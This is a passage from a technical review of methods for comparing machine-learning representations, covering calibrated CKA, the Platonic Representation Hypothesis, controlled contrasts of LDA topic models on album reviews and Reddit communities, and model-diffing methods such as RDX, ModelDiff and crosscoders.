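K is again the centred table of similarities. P is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions the objects spread out in, and P′ is the same quantity for the other model. P is 1 if the objects all lie on a line and n − 1 if they are all equally far apart. For 1,001 objects, the average shuffled CKA is 0.02 if both representations have an effective dimension of 20, and 0.5 if both have an effective dimension of 500.

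Model 1, which grouped the four reviews by genre, and Model 2, which grouped them by verdict, are less similar than a random matching would make them on average. Their CKA is 0.22, while the average over all 24 matchings is 0.47, so 0.22 should not be read as a weak similarity.

Shared nearest neighbours have a much simpler chance level. Each object has k neighbours in one model, and each of these has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among the k neighbours in an unrelated model. The expected score is therefore

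k / (n − 1)

The score expected by chance is 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,001 objects, however wide the models are. For two neighbours among four documents it is 0.67, so the score of 0.75 for Models 1 and 2 was hardly above chance.

The correlation between distance tables also has an average of about zero for unrelated representations, whatever their width. A second problem, however, affects every measure. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks to compare, so they try all the pairs and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the highest of 900 chance scores will usually be well above the average. If M is the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of how much the chance scores vary, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

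μ + 3σ√(log M)

The limit rises slowly, but deeper networks can still look more similar just because there are more pairs to choose from. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so comparisons across model sizes are especially prone to error.

### Using shuffled pairings to set a zero point

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by applying the whole analysis to shuffled data:

1. Calculate the score for the correct pairing of objects. If the analysis covers many pairs of layers, take the highest score.
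2. Shuffle the objects in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and repeat the calculation, including the choice of the highest score.
3. Do this at least 200 times.
4. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the threshold t below which 95% of them lie.
5. Calculate the calibrated score, (s − t)/(1 − t), where s is the real score. If the result is negative, set it to 0.

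A perfect match still scores 1, and anything that chance could easily produce scores 0. If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

The shuffled scores also give a p-value, (1 + m)/(N + 1), where N is the number of shuffles and m is the number that scored at least as high as the real pairing. In tests with unrelated random data, the uncalibrated CKA rose with width, while the calibrated score stayed at zero.

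The method assumes the objects are interchangeable. If a collection contains many reviews by each of several critics, two models may agree only on which critic wrote which review. A full shuffle breaks up these groups and makes the agreement look more impressive than it is. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups, or shuffling whole groups.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

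The main application so far is the proposal by Huh and colleagues that neural networks become more alike as they grow. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They combined 12 language models with 17 image models, which gave 204 pairs, and took the highest score over all layers. Then they calculated how strongly the similarity between the two models in a pair correlated with the ability of the language model:

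| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Unbiased CKA leaves out each object's similarity to itself, the source of much of the inflation in ordinary CKA.

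A correlation of 0.45 for CKA is not negligible, but Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis in place of the original claim, that networks converge on which objects are near each other. The original claim never relied much on CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend" with it.

Calibration weakened the evidence that global similarity grows with ability, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

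*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has since disputed the contrast between near neighbours and global structure. It points out that CKA, unlike shared neighbours, both covers the whole arrangement and depends on the sizes of the distances. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the objects, and counts how many links two models' trees have in common, regardless of length. This measure of overall structure kept its upward trend after calibration.

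You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. In one version, a shared link counted for only about 0.39 if its length differed by 10% between the models. That version left 39% of the original score for near neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter version left less than 6% of either score. This suggests that it is important to distinguish which objects are linked from how far apart they are.

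However, Shi and colleagues found a weakness in the tree measure. A minimum spanning tree always links each object to its nearest neighbour. In their data, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared, so the tree measure mostly captured agreement on nearest neighbours.

They also question the calibration itself. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest effective dimension, even if the best real match is between other layers. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, while a larger one has a raw score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5. Their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.2, so the order reverses. Shi and colleagues checked what calibration did to the CKA trend in four families of language models:

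| Family | Trend with size before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the middle or final layer in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This seems right, but their results don't establish convergence either. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The trends also depended on how the data was prepared. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues didn't limit extreme values for BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. So even the trend in shared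 neighbours, which survives calibration, can depend on a data preparation choice that few readers would notice.

### How much contrast is left between large models

Large models have so far not converged on the same arrangement, at least when they are models of different kinds of data, so comparing them is still useful. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the image model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. The score for ten nearest neighbours was 0.135, well above the chance level of 0.01, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differed on average.

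The ten nearest neighbours among about 1,000 objects are also not very close. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be another car in both models because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the image model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million images and captions, the score fell to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they used the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, whatever its size. The two models therefore agree on broad categories but much less on finer distinctions.

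The growth in similarity may also have slowed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with high scores on reasoning tests were less similar to DINOv2 than expected from the earlier trend.

Models of the same kind of data differ less from one another. In the larger collections, pairs of language models and pairs of image models still had neighbour scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models descriptions of photographs and compared how each model arranged the descriptions within a category, such as one breed of dog. The rank correlations between the models' distance tables were between 0.94 and 0.98. A researcher comparing language models on such material would therefore find very little difference using correlation, and probably more using shared neighbours. Descriptions of photographs leave less room for interpretation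 than album reviews do, so the same models could differ more on reviews.

Shi and colleagues found that the neighbour score for Pythia models differing only in their seed hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captions. Over the same range, the score fell for pairs of image models and fell much faster for pairs of an image model and a language model. A researcher can therefore also test whether agreement falls as the collection grows. If it falls for two models but not for retrained copies, the two models differ in their finer distinctions by more than chance.

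Retrained copies of large models are scarce, though. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost, and the ten 7-billion-parameter copies of Llama 2 are not public. A researcher could instead compare two sizes of model from the same family, but these differ in more than their seeds, so the reference distance would probably be too large. A real difference between two other models could then be mistaken for chance.

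## Changing one modelling decision at a time

LDA models take little compute to train, so they are much easier to retrain than large networks. A researcher can train ten copies of a model, change one setting, train ten more, and check whether the change moved the reviews further than a new seed does. Stine and Deitrick base their method on such comparisons.

### The controlled contrast

A controlled contrast changes one modelling decision and keeps all the others the same. Stine and Deitrick write Σ for the alternatives under comparison, such as 50, 100 and 200 topics. Φ stands for everything that stays fixed, including the texts, the preprocessing, the type of model and the relation measure. Φ[σ] is the distance table that results from combining the fixed decisions with alternative σ, and δ is the structural distance. The contrast is then

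f(Σ | Φ, δ) = { δ(Φ[σᵢ], Φ[σⱼ]) : σᵢ, σⱼ ∈ Σ }

It is the set of structural distances between all pairs of alternatives. The formula has the same form as the structural map for a single model, with models in place of reviews. Three topic counts give three distances. A researcher can use these to see, for instance, whether going from 50 topics to 100 rearranges the reviews more than going from 100 to 200.

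If every distance is zero, the decision has no effect on how the models arrange these objects, and Stine and Deitrick call it "meaningless". Researchers want some decisions to have no effect. An interpretation of album reviews, for example, should not depend on the random seed, so a researcher might first look for settings at which the seed matters least, and only then study the decisions of interest. Stine and Deitrick compare this to calibrating an instrument.

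Changing exactly one thing is hard. Giving a 100-topic model and a 200-topic model the same seed doesn't give them the same starting point, because the program has to fill twice as many topics with random numbers, so the two models would differ by chance as well as by size. Default settings can also change without the researcher noticing. Gensim, a popular program for LDA, has a setting that controls how evenly documents mix their topics, and its default is 1 divided by the number of topics. Doubling the number of topics therefore halves this setting unless the researcher sets it by hand.

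### Ninety models of album reviews

Stine and Deitrick tried the method on 24,378 English-language album reviews from the online music magazine Pitchfork. They chose nine topic counts between 5 and 1,000 and trained ten LDA models for each, each with its own seed. All 90 models had the same training reviews and preprocessing. They then used each model to represent the same 1,000 reviews and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every two reviews, which gave one table per model. Finally, they calculated the Procrustes distance between every two tables.

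Ten models with the same number of topics form 45 pairs. The table below gives the average distance between the two models in a pair, and the models' average distance from an artificial table in which all reviews are equally far apart. The last column is the first average divided by the second.

| Topics | Distance between seeds | Standard deviation | Distance from identical values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
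| 5 | 0.333 | 0.096 | 0.995 | 0.335 |
| 15 | 0.271 | 0.037 | 0.992 | 0.273 |
| 30 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.989 | 0.280 |
| 50 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.987 | 0.281 |
| 100 | 0.259 | 0.024 | 0.982 | 0.264 |
| 200 | 0.249 | 0.016 | 0.972 | 0.256 |
| 500 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 0.934 | 0.344 |
| 750 | 0.320 | 0.023 | 0.907 | 0.353 |
| 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.016 | 0.880 | 0.357 |

Stine and Deitrick conclude that the seed matters most with 5 topics and least with 200. They do so without scoring the topics' quality or comparing the topics themselves.

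The result for 200 topics is more certain than the one for 5. With 5 topics, the distances vary widely between pairs, and their average is only 0.012 higher than for 500 topics. Each model also belongs to nine of the 45 pairs, so one unusual model can shift the average considerably.

The falling distances from the artificial table cause a second problem. The common version of Procrustes distance, with centring and scaling, reports the squared difference that remains after the best rotation. The distance from a table of identical values is then exactly

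1 − E/(n − 1), where E = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

Here n is the number of reviews, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the centred table, which measure how far its rows spread out in each main direction. E is roughly the number of those directions, much like the effective dimension in the formula for shuffled CKA. If Stine and Deitrick used this version, a distance of 0.995 corresponds to about 5 directions and a distance of 0.880 to about 120. When tables spread out in more directions, a rotation can line up more of those directions by chance, so even unrelated tables are somewhat closer together.

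A distance of 0.314 between two models with 1,000 topics is therefore larger, relative to the distance between unrelated models, than the same distance between two models with 5 topics. Dividing by the distance from the artificial table roughly corrects for this, and the seed then matters most with 1,000 topics instead of 5. Dividing by the distance from random tables also puts 1,000 topics first, but by a smaller margin (0.340, against 0.334 for 5 topics). Under both corrections, 200 topics remains the most stable choice. Shuffling the reviews in one of the two models would give a better ceiling than either artificial table, because it keeps the model's own distances.

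Even with 200 topics, changing the seed makes a considerable difference. In the common version of Procrustes distance, 0.249 means that about a quarter of the variation in one table has no match in the other.

Stine and Deitrick then asked how much the number of topics matters. Some researchers consider it crucial and use performance scores to choose it, while others think changing it makes the topics broader or more specific without affecting much else. On average, models with 100 topics were 0.27 away from models with 200, while models that differed only in their seed were 0.26 apart with 100 topics and 0.25 apart with 200. So doubling the number of topics changed the arrangement of the reviews barely more than retraining the same model with a new seed did. A researcher who had trained only one model of each size would have found a distance of about 0.27 and could easily have attributed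 all of it to the number of topics.

To test whether the small remainder is real, a researcher could pool the 20 models, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the average distance between the groups. Repeating this many times would show how often a random split gives an average as high as the original grouping does. For topic counts farther apart, Stine and Deitrick suggest that models with 15, 30 and 50 topics may form one family of similar arrangements and models with 500, 750 and 1,000 another, but only as a possibility for further analysis.

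They also repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation instead of Procrustes distance. Over all 4,005 pairs of the 90 models, the two measures correlated at −0.99. The sign is negative because one measures difference and the other similarity. This partly answers the worry that rotating a distance table could hide real differences, since Pearson correlation involves no rotation. However, the pairs range from models that differ only in their seed to models with 5 and 1,000 topics, and two measures agree more easily over such a wide range. They could still disagree about whether models with 100 and 200 topics differ by more than chance.

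Stine and Deitrick chose LDA and the album reviews only to demonstrate the method. They left the interpretation of the results to a future article, which does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. So we know how far a change of seed or topic count moves the reviews as a whole, but not which reviews moved or whether the changes would matter to a music historian.

### Preprocessing choices

All 90 models started from the same preprocessed text, so the album study can't show how much the preprocessing mattered. The political scientists Denny and Spirling (2018) examined this question with other collections in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning* and found that preprocessing choices have "profound effects on the results of real models for real data".

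They also explain why researchers have trouble making these choices well. Theories about the subject are usually too vague to help. A theory of how parties compete, for instance, is unlikely to specify whether to delete numbers from their manifestos. Advice from work on classifiers isn't necessarily useful either. Someone who trains a classifier can keep whichever preprocessing gives the highest accuracy, but a topic model has no labels to calculate accuracy from.

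Denny and Spirling therefore developed a statistical procedure, with free software called preText, for testing how sensitive a finding is to preprocessing choices on a particular collection. Researchers can use it to see when their results are likely to depend on choices they may have made out of habit. It doesn't pick the correct preprocessing, so they still need their own knowledge of the subject to decide what to do.

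### Fourteen communities on Reddit

A researcher can also study the effect of a preprocessing decision. The historian Stephen Prothero argued that Henry Steel Olcott, an early American convert to Buddhism, expressed his religious life in Buddhist words but still thought like an American Protestant. If Prothero is right, a model that relies on vocabulary would place Olcott's writings near other Buddhist texts, but removing the Buddhist words during preprocessing might lead the model to place them elsewhere.

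Stine, Deitrick and Agarwal (2021), in *Using Information Divergence to Differentiate Deep from Superficial Resemblances among Discourses*, applied this idea to 14 communities on the discussion website Reddit. Most of them focus on a religion or on spirituality, such as r/Buddhism, r/Islam, r/Sikh and r/Awakened, and r/Philosophy served as a contrast. They collected each community's discussions up to the end of 2019 and ranked all 91 pairs of communities from most to least similar, in three ways:

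1. By how often each community used each of 22,742 words.
2. By how much of each community's text belonged to each of 250 LDA topics.
3. By LDA topics again, after removing the words that most clearly distinguished the communities.

To choose the words for removal, they first dropped 7,400 that did not occur in every community. For each remaining word, they calculated its contribution to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two communities:

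p(w) log₂( p(w)/q(w) )

Here p(w) is the word's share of the text in one community and q(w) is its share in the other. If a word makes up 0.1% of the first community's text and 0.05% of the second's, its contribution is 0.001 bits, which is the threshold they used. They removed a word if its contribution exceeded this for any pair of communities, in either direction. The rule mainly affects words that are both common and distinctive, such as "buddha" and "dharma" in r/Buddhism. It removed another 1,473 words, which left the vocabulary 39% smaller than the original.

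Each change reordered the pairs:

| Change | Total change in rank | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|
| From words to topics | 1,158 | 12.7 |
| From topics to topics without distinctive words | 1,074 | 11.8 |
| From words to topics without distinctive words | 1,958 | 21.5 |

If the second ranking were random, the expected total would be (91² − 1)/3 = 2,760. Removing the distinctive words therefore caused about 39% as much reordering as a random ranking would, and the two changes together caused about 71% as much.

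Stine and colleagues found the largest jump between r/Sikh and r/Judaism, which rose from the 80th most similar pair to the 4th. Removing distinctive words may not explain the whole jump, because the comparison also switched from words to topics. The two steps can be separated for r/Philosophy and r/Awakened. That pair ranked 23rd by words, 67th by topics and 87th after the distinctive words were removed, so more than two thirds of the fall came from switching to topics.

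The second step also changed more than the vocabulary. For the original text, Stine and colleagues kept discussions with at least 35 words after preprocessing and trained their models on a sample of 75,000 discussions from r/Islam. For the reduced text, they kept only discussions with at least 50 words and no longer needed to sample r/Islam. These differences may have had little effect, but a strict contrast would use the same discussions both times. They also averaged their results over five samples of the text, and how much ranks vary between samples would be a natural baseline for the totals in the table.

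The removal rule also has a weakness. r/Bahai had only 4,248 discussions, while r/Christianity had over 270,000, so a rare word can easily be missing from r/Bahai even if it has nothing to do with any religion. Stine and colleagues acknowledge that they tried the full analysis with only one threshold, which they picked after looking at the words that different thresholds would remove.

Removing the words that distinguish the communities was bound to make them look more alike overall, so the order of the pairs is more informative than the similarities themselves. *Computational Methods for Comparing Discourses*, Stine, Deitrick and Agarwal's summary of this work, reports that r/Philosophy also moved closer to the others in absolute terms, but by less than they moved towards each other.

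Stine and colleagues call the similarities that remain "deep" and those that disappear "superficial", but this interpretation is disputable. Someone who thinks "dharma" has no real equivalent outside the traditions that use it would say that removing the word removed part of the religion. The rankings can't settle this disagreement, but they show which pairs of communities it matters for.

### Changing the texts instead of the model

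A researcher can instead keep the type of model fixed and vary the texts it learns from. Differences between the resulting models then come from the texts or from the people who selected them.

Ted Underwood's *The Life Cycles of Genres* (2016) uses this design to study literary genres, whose boundaries critics have never agreed on. Underwood notes that some scholars count both Agatha Christie and the Newgate novel, an early nineteenth-century type of crime story, as crime fiction. Others believe that genres change constantly or replace each other every generation. Any single set of labels would favour one side.

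In *Machine Learning and Human Perspective*, Underwood (2020) trained models of genre on groups of books that different people had put together at different times, from Edwardian advertisers to present-day librarians. He argues that learning algorithms are bad at being objective but very good at absorbing the perspective of whoever chose their examples, which makes them useful for comparing perspectives. He found that science fiction was more stable across two centuries than fantasy, even though its change of name from "scientific romance" might suggest a break in its history.

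The same approach would help with the religion classifier. A researcher could train one classifier on labels based on Tylor's definition and another on labels based on Durkheim's, have both rate the same texts, and see where their ratings differ. If each classifier gives every text a probability of being religious, the distance between two texts can be the difference between their probabilities, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

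But different people's selections usually differ in more than perspective. An advertiser in 1905 could not list a novel from 1950, so a model trained on the advertiser's books also learns the language of an earlier period. One list may also be much longer than another. A researcher can match the lists for length and, where they overlap, for period. Training two models on random halves of the same list gives a reference point, as a new seed does for a topic model.

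In an essay for Startwords, a publication of Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Underwood concludes that bias in a collection used for historical comparison is usually a reason to build more collections and train more models, so that they reflect a wider range of biases. He adds that this becomes difficult when each model takes a lot of computing power to train.

Stine and colleagues also used the reverse design on Reddit, training separate topic models on each community. The topics of two such models can have very different words, so the researchers compared how the models applied their topics to the same texts. A topic in one model corresponds to a topic in another if the two models tend to assign them to the same texts. Topics about abortion in the r/Christianity models corresponded to topics about vegetarianism in the r/Buddhism models.

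Stine and colleagues take this as a sign that the two communities discuss contentious ethical questions in similar ways. This is plausible, but a model trained on r/Buddhism has to describe every text with the topics it has. If none of them is about abortion, vegetarianism may simply be the nearest topic for a text on that subject.

### When decisions interact

A one-at-a-time test can miss a decision's effect completely if the effect depends on another decision. Suppose there are four short reviews, again two about jazz and two about rap, with one favourable and one hostile review of each genre. Every review contains the name of its genre twice, an instrument typical of the genre twice, and a word of praise or criticism once. A favourable jazz review, for example, contains "jazz" twice, "saxophone" twice and "superb" once. The table gives the cosine distances for four ways of preprocessing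 the reviews.

| Words removed | Same genre | Same verdict | Nothing in common | Correlation with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Genre names | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Instruments | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.40 |

Removing either the genre names or the instruments hardly changes how the reviews group, because whichever remains still indicates the genre. Removing both leaves only the verdict, and the reviews regroup completely. A researcher who tested each removal only separately would conclude that neither matters.

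Real collections are full of this kind of redundancy. If a program deleted only "buddha" from r/Buddhism, the words "dharma", "sutta" and "mahayana" would still identify the community. By removing thousands of words together, Stine and colleagues could find an effect that removing them one by one would probably have missed.

Using a true distance such as Procrustes doesn't solve the problem. Let T₀₀ be the original distance table, T₁₀ and T₀₁ the tables after each single change, and T₁₁ the table after both. The distances must satisfy

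δ(T₀₀, T₁₁) ≤ δ(T₀₀, T₁₀) + δ(T₁₀, T₁₁)

A one-at-a-time test measures the effect of the first change alone, δ(T₀₀, T₁₀), and of the second change alone, δ(T₀₀, T₀₁). It doesn't measure the effect of the second change after the first, δ(T₁₀, T₁₁), so the combined effect can be large even when both measured effects are small.

The Reddit study has three of the four combinations needed to check for an interaction. It compares words and topics on the full vocabulary, but only topics on the reduced one. A ranking by the frequencies of the remaining words would show whether removing the distinctive words is enough to bring r/Sikh and r/Judaism close together, or whether the model must also group words into topics.

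In the album study, Stine and Deitrick trained ten models for every topic count, so they could measure one interaction, between the seed and the number of topics. Two models that differed only in seed were on average 0.249 apart with 200 topics and 0.333 apart with 5. Suppose a researcher had measured the effect of the seed only with 200 topics, and then found a distance of 0.30 between two models with 5 topics and different preprocessing. That distance would look like an effect of the preprocessing, although changing only the seed produces a larger distance on average with 5 topics.

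The number of models needed to test every combination of decisions grows quickly. Seven yes-or-no preprocessing choices, such as whether to delete numbers or convert the text to lower case, give 2⁷ = 128 versions of a collection. With nine topic counts and ten seeds for each version, a researcher would have to train 11,520 models. Changing one decision at a time from a single starting point takes only 160. A compromise is to repeat the comparison of interest from a few starting points, for instance by comparing 100 and 200 topics both with and without very common words. If the result differs between starting points, it depends on the combination of decisions and not on the number of topics alone.

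A modelling decision can also interact with the collection. On album reviews, going from 100 to 200 topics changed the arrangement little more than a new seed did, but the same step might have a much larger effect on scriptures or court records. Stine and Deitrick propose testing this by calculating the distances between the same set of models on each collection and comparing the resulting tables. If the tables match, lessons about the models from one collection should carry over to others. If they don't, the way the models differ on a collection provides information about that collection. Stine and Deitrick leave open which result is more common.

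## Finding what two models represent differently

The average structural distance between 100-topic and 200-topic models of the album reviews was 0.27. That distance can't show which reviews moved or what they have in common, which a music historian would also want to know. Model diffing is the search for specific differences between models. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program.

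The simplest method is to subtract one distance table from the other and sort the pairs by the size of the difference. For Models 1 and 2 of the four reviews, this gives:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| BD | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| AC | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| CD | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| AD | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| BC | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The review pairs AB and CD are closer together in Model 1, and the pairs AC and BD are closer together in Model 2. Reading the reviews shows that the two reviews within each pair share a genre in AB and CD, and a verdict in AC and BD.

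The list is much harder to use with 1,000 reviews and 499,500 pairs. Each review belongs to 999 pairs, so a single review that moved a long way can fill the top of the list. If one model's distances are larger overall, the differences mostly reflect that change in scale. Some pairs' distances also change whenever the seed does. A researcher who has ten copies of each model can reduce the effect of the seed by averaging the ten tables for each setting before subtracting.

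### Groups that only one model keeps together

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, turned the list of pairs into small groups of examples that a person can look at. Their method, RDX, starts from two models' representations of the same items and finds groups that model A places close together and model B does not:

1. In each model, rank all the other items by their distance from item i, with 1 for the nearest. These ranks replace the distances, which removes differences in scale.
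2. Compare the ranks. If item j has rank a in model A and rank b in model B, the difference is g = tanh(γ(a − b)/min(a, b)). The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits.
3. Convert each difference into an affinity, exp(−βg), where β is another adjustable constant, and average the values for i to j and j to i. Pairs that are much closer in A than in B get the highest affinities.
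4. Divide the items into groups with high affinities inside them, using a standard method called spectral clustering. Drop the group with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains items that both models arrange similarly.
5. From each remaining group, show the item and neighbours with the highest affinities, as a grid of 9 to 25 images.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. Suppose one item has rank 1 in model A and rank 101 in model B, while another has ranks 500 and 600. Both pairs of ranks differ by 100, but with γ = 1, g is −1.00 for the first item and only −0.20 for the second. Swapping the models gives the groups specific to B.

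Kondapaneni and colleagues first tried RDX on differences they had created. They trained two networks on the same images of handwritten digits, some upside down. One network learned one label for each digit, whether upright or upside down, and the other learned separate labels for the two orientations. The RDX grids for the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s, as expected. Two common methods, which look for concepts in each model separately, produced grids with no clear pattern. In another test, on two stages of a single training run, such methods picked nearly the same images for both stages. This is because they tend to select the clearest examples of each concept, and two similar models rarely differ on those.

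RDX also did best on the binary success rate, the share of pairs in a model's grids that are closer in that model than in the other. This is weaker evidence than the digit test, because RDX chooses its pairs for almost exactly this property. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that two methods can have the same rate and still produce grids about quite different things.

They then compared DINO and DINOv2, two image models from Meta, without knowing in advance how their representations differed. Meta trained DINOv2 on a much larger collection of images. On photographs of three kinds of primate, a simple classifier did almost equally well with either model's representations, reaching 91.8% accuracy with DINO's and 92.1% with DINOv2's. But the images in each DINO grid often shared a type of scene, such as animals behind fencing or far away among branches, while DINOv2's grids were organized more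 by the kind of primate. One DINOv2 grid contained tan gibbons and another contained gibbons with white fur on their chins. The training data and the training method both changed between the two models, so the comparison can't show which one caused the difference.

They also compared CLIP, a model of images and captions, with a version fine-tuned (trained further) on nature photographs. For photographs of four maple species, four of the fine-tuned model's five grids each contained only one species. Every CLIP grid contained more than one species, and two consisted mainly of red maples.

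RDX can first apply a linear transformation to one model to make it as similar as possible to the other. With this step, a group of maples in autumn colours disappeared from the CLIP comparison. Both models had the information needed to form the group, but the fine-tuned one gave that information less weight. Aligning the models first should therefore be the choice for finding out what information a model contains, but probably not for someone who uses a model's distances to organize a collection, because alignment changes those distances.

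All of these tests used images, but RDX needs only two distance tables, so a researcher could apply it to topic models of reviews. The main practical difference is that someone would have to read nine reviews instead of glancing at nine pictures. The clustering step produces groups for any two models, even copies that differ only in their random seed. Comparing two such copies first would show which groups can arise by chance.

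### Concepts that one model can't supply to the other

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, tested more directly whether one model contains the information that another uses. They cut photographs into patches, since a patch is more likely than a whole photograph to show only one thing, and recorded each model's activations. They then split the first model's activations into two tables:

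A₁ ≈ U₁W₁

Each row of W₁ is a concept, a pattern of activation that recurs across many patches. U₁ gives the strength of each concept in each patch. A linear regression predicts U₁ from the second model's activations, A₂. If the predicted strengths of a concept correlate closely with the real ones, the second model contains the same information. A correlation near zero means a linear regression can't recover the concept from the second model, although the model could still represent it in a more complicated form.

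One test of the method used two networks trained on the same bird photographs, with small pink squares added to some of them. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a species of duck, so it helped to identify them. For the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it did not help to identify any. Both networks had an accuracy of about 34%. The method found a pink-square concept in the first network, and predictions of that concept from the second network's activations had a correlation of about zero with its actual values. Two other concepts had high correlations, as expected, since the square was the only intended difference between the networks.

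Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared ordinary image models, most of them trained on the same large collection, ImageNet. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. One exception was a concept in ResNet-50 that responded to hands lifting barbells. Predictions from another model, ViT-S, were too low for patches with people and too high for patches with weight plates. Examining these errors was important because two models can agree on the patches where a concept is strongest and disagree on the rest.

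A concept that the first model has and the second lacks may not affect the first model's decisions. To check for this, the researchers replaced one concept's strengths in the first model with the values predicted from the second, then ran the rest of the first model as usual. Replacing a poorly predicted concept changed the model's output if the concept was important to its decisions, and had little effect otherwise.

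### Tracing a difference to the training examples

Two models can label a photograph correctly while relying on different training examples. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, developed an earlier method that looks for this kind of difference. For each test photograph x, it trains many models on random parts of the training set and records how well each one classifies x. It then fits an approximation in which each training example adds a fixed amount:

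f(x, S′) ≈ sum of θ(x, i) over all training examples i in S′

f(x, S′) is the result for x when the model is trained on S′, a part of the training set. The list of values θ(x, i), called a datamodel, shows roughly how much each training example i contributes to the classification of x.

A datamodel has one number per training example, so datamodels from two learning algorithms can be compared example by example, even if one algorithm produces neural networks and the other decision trees. This only works if both algorithms use the same training set, which the other methods in this section don't require.

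The next step removes what the two algorithms have in common. Suppose only two training photographs matter for a test photograph of a spider, one showing a spider on a leaf and the other a spider in a web. After scaling, the datamodel is (0.8, 0.6) for the first algorithm and (1, 0) for the second. Subtracting the part of the first datamodel that points in the same direction as the second, (0.8, 0), leaves (0, 0.6), which is the first algorithm's extra reliance on the web photograph. Shah and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find combinations of training examples that recur in these remainders, and collected the test photographs that fit each combination best.

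They applied this to networks trained on animal photographs with and without data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training images). Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%. One group they found consisted of spiders with webs in the background, which suggested that the networks trained with augmentation relied more on webs. Shah and colleagues tested this by laying a faint web pattern over the test images. Average confidence in the label "spider" rose by 11% in networks trained with augmentation and by 1% in the others.

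In another comparison, all the networks learned to tell land birds from water birds using the same photographs, but some had first trained on ImageNet. A yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% in the networks without ImageNet training and lowered it slightly in the others. Human faces in the background raised that confidence by up to 4%, but only in the networks that had trained on ImageNet.

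When Shah and colleagues limited ModelDiff to test images on which both algorithms made the same prediction, they found similar differences, so the method can reveal differences that don't show up in the output. It also averages over many training runs, which reduces the influence of any one seed but takes a lot of compute. *TRAK* (2023) later described a faster way to estimate the influence of training examples, and recovered the spider-web result with one hundredth of the computation.

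Shah and colleagues compared classifiers, but a researcher could probably adapt the idea to topic models by having the datamodel predict the distance between two reviews. The datamodel would then show which training reviews move those two closer together or farther apart.

### A shared dictionary for two language models

Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model many times, so they usually compare finished models. Most of these studies compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version fine-tuned for a purpose such as chat. The fine-tuned model has been trained on all of the base model's data, plus the extra data. Since fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training, researchers expect the changes to be limited and easier to find.

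Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this by describing a model's activations as combinations of entries from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary note, learns one dictionary for two models. If h is a model's activation for a piece of text x, then

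h_base(x) ≈ Σ f(j, x) d_base(j) + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ f(j, x) d_chat(j) + b_chat

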